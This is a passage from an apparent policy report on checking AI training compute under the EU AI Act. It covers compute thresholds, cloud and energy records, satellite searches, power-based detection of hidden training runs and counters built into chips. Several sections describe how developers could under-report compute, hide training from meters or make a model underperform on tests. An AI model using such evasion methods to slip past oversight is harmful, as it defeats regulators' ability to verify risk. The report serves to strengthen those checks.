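Lowering the filter to 10²⁴ fixes this at little cost. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest limiting each benchmark to about $1,000 and three working days. Training with 10²⁴ operations costs roughly $700,000 at the price Erben and colleagues use, so running six benchmarks would add less than 1 per cent to the training cost, plus staff time. The example run would then be tested whichever chips its developer used. The filter would still have to fall as training methods improve, and the EU's existing threshold of 10²³ for general-purpose models may be a better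 level.

The choice of reference model matters just as much. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 2.79 in the same table. If the regulator replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview, the rule would no longer cover DeepSeek-V3, even though its capabilities hadn't changed. A cutoff that moves with the leading models fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. But it fits poorly with the premise that duties should depend on harm, because a model that could help an attacker in February can still do so in July. A regulator worried about a particular danger needs a fixed cutoff on a test of that danger, in addition to any moving one.

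The AI Act's structure is closest to the rule that covers a model on either ground. The provider has to show that a model above 10²⁵ operations does not pose systemic risk, while the Commission has to show that a model below that threshold does. For Llama 3.1 405B, a score of 0.52 would support the provider's case but should not settle it, particularly since Meta published the parameters and anyone can train the model further. For DeepSeek-V3, a score of 1.83 would give the Commission a reason to start an inquiry, if somebody had run the tests.

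## What an outsider can check

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the main regulatory regimes and found that they depend on training compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical method for confirming them.

An official has two separate tasks, which are checking the compute figure for a run that a developer has declared and finding runs that nobody has declared. The official knows whom to ask about a declared run and roughly what the answer should be, but may have to find the chips first if the run is undeclared. An undeclared run is easier to find if the model is on sale in the EU, because the model is public even if its compute is not. If a company uses a model only internally, or trains it in breach of a treaty, the hardware may be the only evidence.

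### Comparing a developer's own figures

The least intrusive check needs only documents. Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must record the compute and time used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can ask for these records. An official can then estimate the number of training operations from parameters and tokens, estimate it again from chip-hours, and compare the two. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, but a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that the provider had broken the rules.

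Comparing the two estimates is a good way to catch gross under-reporting but a poor way to catch the moderate kind that matters near a threshold. For example, if a developer uses version A's chips to train a model with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the run takes 12.5 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer declares only half of its training tokens, the model-based estimate falls to 9 × 10²⁴ and the two estimates differ by a factor of two, which could be an honest error. If it also reports 20 per cent utilisation, which is still within the normal range, the estimates agree exactly. But a developer that tried to pass off a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations as 9 × 10²⁴ would have to claim 4 per cent utilisation, which no official should believe.

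A tenfold gap is a good reason to ask for the training logs, but it doesn't prove fraud. The twelvefold gap in the Thomson researchers' pretraining figures, for example, probably came from mistaking busy time for utilisation.

Officials can confirm a few of the inputs themselves. For example, anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public. The number of training tokens can't be determined from the finished model, so that part of the calculation still depends on the developer's records.

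### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent their chips, and cloud companies record how many chips each customer used, of what type, for how long and on what network. They need these records for billing, which is why Ansari rates them as usable today. The records also come from a company other than the one under investigation.

These records show how much hardware a customer had, but not how many operations it performed. An official who multiplied the chip-hours by peak throughput would get an upper bound of 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations for version A of the example run, 3 × 10²⁵ for version B and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for version C. The true count is 9 × 10²⁴ for all three, so the bound overstates it by a factor of 2.5 to 4. The official could use the bound to confirm that a small developer is below the threshold, but not to show that a developer near the threshold has crossed it.

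The records also give some idea of what the customer was doing. A customer who used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks was probably doing a large training run. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but the users in that test weren't trying to hide anything.

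To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their large customers, much as banks must under money-laundering law. A company could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. President Biden's executive order set a precedent by requiring identity checks on foreign customers. But nobody adds up one customer's use across several clouds. Ansari expects such a scheme to need more work on coordination than on technology.

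Cloud records are of little use when the developer owns its data centres. They are also less independent when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google.

### Energy, test scores and witnesses

Energy use gives a third estimate. Suppose each of version A's chips draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. The run then uses 6.25 gigawatt-hours. Dividing the energy on the electricity bill by one kilowatt gives 6.25 million chip-hours, but the official needs the chips' speed to convert that into operations. At version A's speed the answer is 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but at version B's it would be 1.35 × 10²⁵. An electricity bill is therefore more a check on chip-hours than on operations. It is useful because the electricity company has its own meter, though a bill for a whole site also includes the energy used for everything else there.

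An official can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, without any technical records. Scaling laws predict how well a model should perform for a given amount of compute, so the official can use them in reverse. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that supposedly fall well below the threshold.

Estimates of compute inferred from a model's performance can be very wrong. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 1 per cent error in measuring loss changes the inferred compute by about a fifth. A larger error comes from assuming that developers have equally good methods. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. A surprisingly good score justifies questioning the developer, but the explanation may simply be better methods or a good teacher model. A poor score is even weaker evidence of how much compute was used, since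 a developer can make a model underperform.

Whistleblowers can help with both tasks. An engineer who worked on a run knows whether it happened, what it was for and perhaps which numbers in the report are wrong. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and Erben and colleagues propose the same protections for employees of cloud companies. Nobody can give an error rate for this method. It works best for large projects because they have many employees. It also gives officials a reason to request documents they would not have known to ask for.

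### Finding chips that nobody has declared

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an ID and record who owns it from manufacture to disposal. This is more practical for advanced chips than for most goods because so few companies can make them. Ansari considers a registry achievable in the near term and notes that analysts can already track part of the chip trade through customs data.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used existing records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the remaining 4.5 million probably belong to known firms too, but the paper estimates that around a million may have no identifiable owner. A registry started now would cover new chips but miss that million unless their owners came forward. It would also show who has the hardware, but not what they do with it.

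Larger sites are easier to find by physical search. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a site that large needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, since a steady load of 100 kilowatts stands out less than one of 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, nobody can entirely rule out a deliberately hidden site.

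The usefulness of satellite searches depends on the threshold. At version A's speed, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to pick out, would take about 290 days, which a patient developer might accept. The same site would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁶. Satellite searches therefore suit California's threshold of 10²⁶ much better than the EU's 10²⁵, and they would be close to useless for the very low limits in some treaty proposals.

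Inspectors can settle many of these doubts by visiting. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous.

### Estimating operations from power and other signals

A more intrusive approach is to measure the chips while they work. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher ran simulated language-model training on two NVIDIA V100s, chips from 2017. The researcher tried to estimate the number of operations from power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, without looking at the code.

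The test covered 88 configurations, which varied features such as the model's width, its depth and the length of the text. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits. A simple formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1 per cent. Dropping the memory and network readings reduced it to 12.9 per cent, so those readings were adding more noise than information. A small neural network reduced the error to 10.4 per cent. When the researcher designed workloads to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the worst estimate was 41 per cent too low.

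The median error of 10.4 per cent is well within the 30 per cent that the Commission allows in developers' own estimates. But half of the errors were larger, and an under-estimate of 41 per cent would make a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations look like 8.9 × 10²⁴. The readings also came from the chips' own sensors, which an outsider would have to trust. The results cover only two chips and may not hold for a cluster of 10,000.

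Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, consider a harder case and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They assume a perfect power meter that the operator cannot touch, and an operator who controls everything else. They then calculate the most work the operator could hide from the meter, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format.

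For NVIDIA's A100, hidden work could equal at most 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This theoretical limit is reached only if every uncertainty favours the operator at once. In a demonstration, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the machine's capacity while matching the energy use of an honest run. Both figures assume that somebody has confirmed the declared work and its number format.

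The ceiling falls as the verifier learns more. If the verifier can rerun the declared work on similar hardware and measure its energy, the ceiling drops to 0.34. Limiting the hidden work to realistic language-model computation lowers it to 0.071, and ruling out the power draw of a cold, idle chip lowers it to 0.059. But rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the original chips, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method for determining it is ready to deploy. Even a ceiling of 0.059 is slightly too high to show that the example run stayed below the EU threshold. If the A100 result held for version A's chips, that share of their capacity would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run is only 10²⁴ below the threshold.

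Power is better at showing *whether* chips are training a model. Training repeats the same cycle of computation and communication, about once a second in a large run, and this leaves a rhythm in the power supply. Several teams tested this in 2026:

| Test | Signal | Detection | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings that NVIDIA chips report once a second | 98.2% accuracy overall, but 43–87% on the hardest disguised work | Someone must stop the operator from altering the readings |
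| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | A meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% of runs within five minutes, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data only |
| Kimpson | A current probe on one chip's power supply | At least 99.9% of five-second samples | One chip and a very small model |

Rahman and Tajdari recorded more than 1,400 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). Their software wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the non-training work as training. That could mean many false alarms at a large cloud company. The company could reduce them with a stricter setting, but the software would then miss more training.

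The simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers who studied hidden computation, also included operators who try to avoid detection. The most effective approach hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, this approach also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. An operator who avoided detection might therefore get a much worse model for the same money.

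Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used software that learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If that recording includes training, the software can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

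None of these three tests estimates how many operations a run used. They would help catch a company that claimed its chips were only answering customers' questions, but not one that admitted to training and reported half the operations it used.

Replaying part of the training could fill some of that gap. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector reruns a short stretch of training from one copy and checks that it produces the next. This gives good evidence that the declared work took place, but doesn't show whether the same chips did other work. The inspector also needs access to the model and its data, perhaps on a computer that both sides trust. Ansari says such protocols still need research.

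### Counters built into chips

Chips could count their own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for this, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Almost all of the relevant work runs on the Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, so a tool that measures only those circuits misses very little. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates that each processing block on an H100 performs 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its Tensor Cores, compared with 256 32-bit operations on its ordinary circuits.

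The problem is that the chip's owner controls the software that reads the counters. Ansari thinks existing counters could support domestic rules where companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest option against anyone determined to cheat. Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, raise the same problem with current chips in general, and look for signs of activity in timing and memory behaviour that don't depend on the manufacturer's counters.

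*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small separate processor to each AI chip. The processor would sit inside a sealed enclosure, monitor all data going in and out of the chip, and record the operations performed. The enclosure would at least reveal any tampering, and stricter versions would disable the chip in response.

Adding up these records across a cluster is hard because chips constantly exchange results, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, chip 2 would report 3,000 and chip 1 would add its own 2,000 again, giving a total of 5,000 when only 3,000 operations took place.

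Petrie and Aarne's solution is to keep a separate entry for every chip:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, a new identity and a count of zero.
2. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches its whole log.
3. The receiving chip adds any entries it doesn't already have. Where both logs contain the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate goes with it, listing every chip that could have contributed and how much work each had done.

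In the small example, chip 1 correctly ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for chip 2. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is negligible compared with the data the chips normally exchange.

Data from outside the cluster needs a separate rule, because a developer could otherwise stop a run just below the limit, save the model, and load it again as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a delay before anyone can use it. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting.

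The resulting total would be more reliable than a developer's estimate, but it would include operations that the Commission leaves out. A counter includes recomputation, which could raise version A's total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The log would probably also include a teacher model's training, since that work influenced the student. The total for the student model described earlier would then be 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations instead of the Commission's 8.3 × 10²⁴. Either the law would have to change to match the counter, or officials would have to accept the developer's explanation of what to subtract.

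Most of this is still only proposed. Ansari rates chip-level metering "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. NVIDIA's existing security features can verify the software on one chip but not yet a job spread over many, so they cannot yet verify any large training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in counters would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier. If manufacturers started today, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Replacing an existing part, such as the network card, would be quicker, but the new part would be easier to disconnect. New firmware would be quicker still, but only as secure as the chip it runs on.

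### Whether the evidence can tell 8-bit from 16-bit work

A power reading cannot reliably show which number format a chip is using. Energy per operation does depend on the format. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a 13.5-fold difference between 32-bit floating point, which used the most energy, and 8-bit integers, which used the least. But energy also depends on the numbers being processed, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. In 16-bit work, this made the energy vary from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The lowest figure for 8-bit work was 0.79, and a similar spread would put the highest at about 1.5, so the two ranges overlap.

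The format also changes the conversion from energy to operations. Suppose a meter shows that a set of A100s used 10¹³ joules, about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. If the chips did 16-bit work, they performed between 4.6 × 10²⁴ and 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. If they did the 8-bit work that uses the least energy per operation, they performed 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The two-chip experiment doesn't help here because all of its workloads were 16-bit.

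A chip counter can distinguish number formats if it records the type of each instruction the chip runs. Recording only how long the Tensor Cores were busy is not enough, because an H100 completes twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the added processor could read the programs sent to the chip, which specify the format.

| Evidence | Does it reveal the format? | Effect of getting the format wrong |
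|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | No | None, if all operations count equally |
| Chip-hours and cloud records | No | Doubles or halves the estimate |
| Energy | Not reliably | Up to about 25-fold on an A100, if the data are also unknown |
| Test scores | No | About 5–8% for 8-bit training |
| Counter of busy time | No | Doubles or halves the estimate |
| Counter of instructions | Yes | Does not arise |

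This is another practical argument for counting all operations equally. Under a bit-weighted rule, the reported figure would depend on the number format, and outsiders today can see almost nothing that would confirm which format was used.

### Evidence in other countries and from other chips

Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. The Commission can demand documents from a company that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Its power to make an American or Asian cloud company hand over a customer's records is much less clear. Compulsory reporting by cloud companies would need either European law that applies abroad or an agreement with other governments, above all the United States.

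Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily request records from their cloud companies and pass them on as proof. This seems the most promising option for now. A customer can usually obtain its own invoices without any treaty, and the Commission could ask for them when a declared figure looks odd. Refusing would at least draw attention to the developer. The method would not detect undeclared runs, and a developer with its own data centres abroad has no independent invoices to show.

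Even with access, an inspector would find different measurement tools on different chips. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) describes how NVIDIA and AMD each have their own software for reading power and activity. Estimates built on one manufacturer's detailed counters transfer poorly to another's chips, or even to the next generation. Google's and Huawei's chips differ again. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA products. Software trained on one of the company's data-centre chips was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another, but accuracy sometimes fell below 50 per cent, worse than chance, between consumer and data-centre chips.

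External meters avoid software incompatibility because they measure electricity. They still need calibration for each type of chip, and someone has to install them. For ordinary regulation, it would be simpler to ask every cloud company for the few facts that don't depend on the manufacturer: chip model, number of chips, hours of use, and energy consumed.

### How checkable each measure is

Measures are easier to verify when they rely on somebody other than the developer. Reference chip-hours therefore rate well when the developer rents its chips, and effective compute rates poorly. Capability tests are the only measure an outsider can apply without training records, but the developer must give access to the model. The ratings below assume the methods available in December 2026.

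| Measure | Rating | What an outsider can confirm | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Medium | Whether the figure is plausible, usually to within a factor of two; an upper limit from cloud records | Training tokens, utilisation, number format, and which work belongs to the model |
| Reference chip-hours | High for rented chips, low for the developer's own | Type and number of chips and hours of use, from invoices; a rough check from electricity bills | Which hours went into which model |
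| Effective compute | Low | Only what is confirmable in the raw count | The efficiency factor, including the reference runs and test conditions |
| Capability tests | High for a good score, low for a poor one | That the model has an ability, once it exists and the outsider has access | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether a poor score is genuine |
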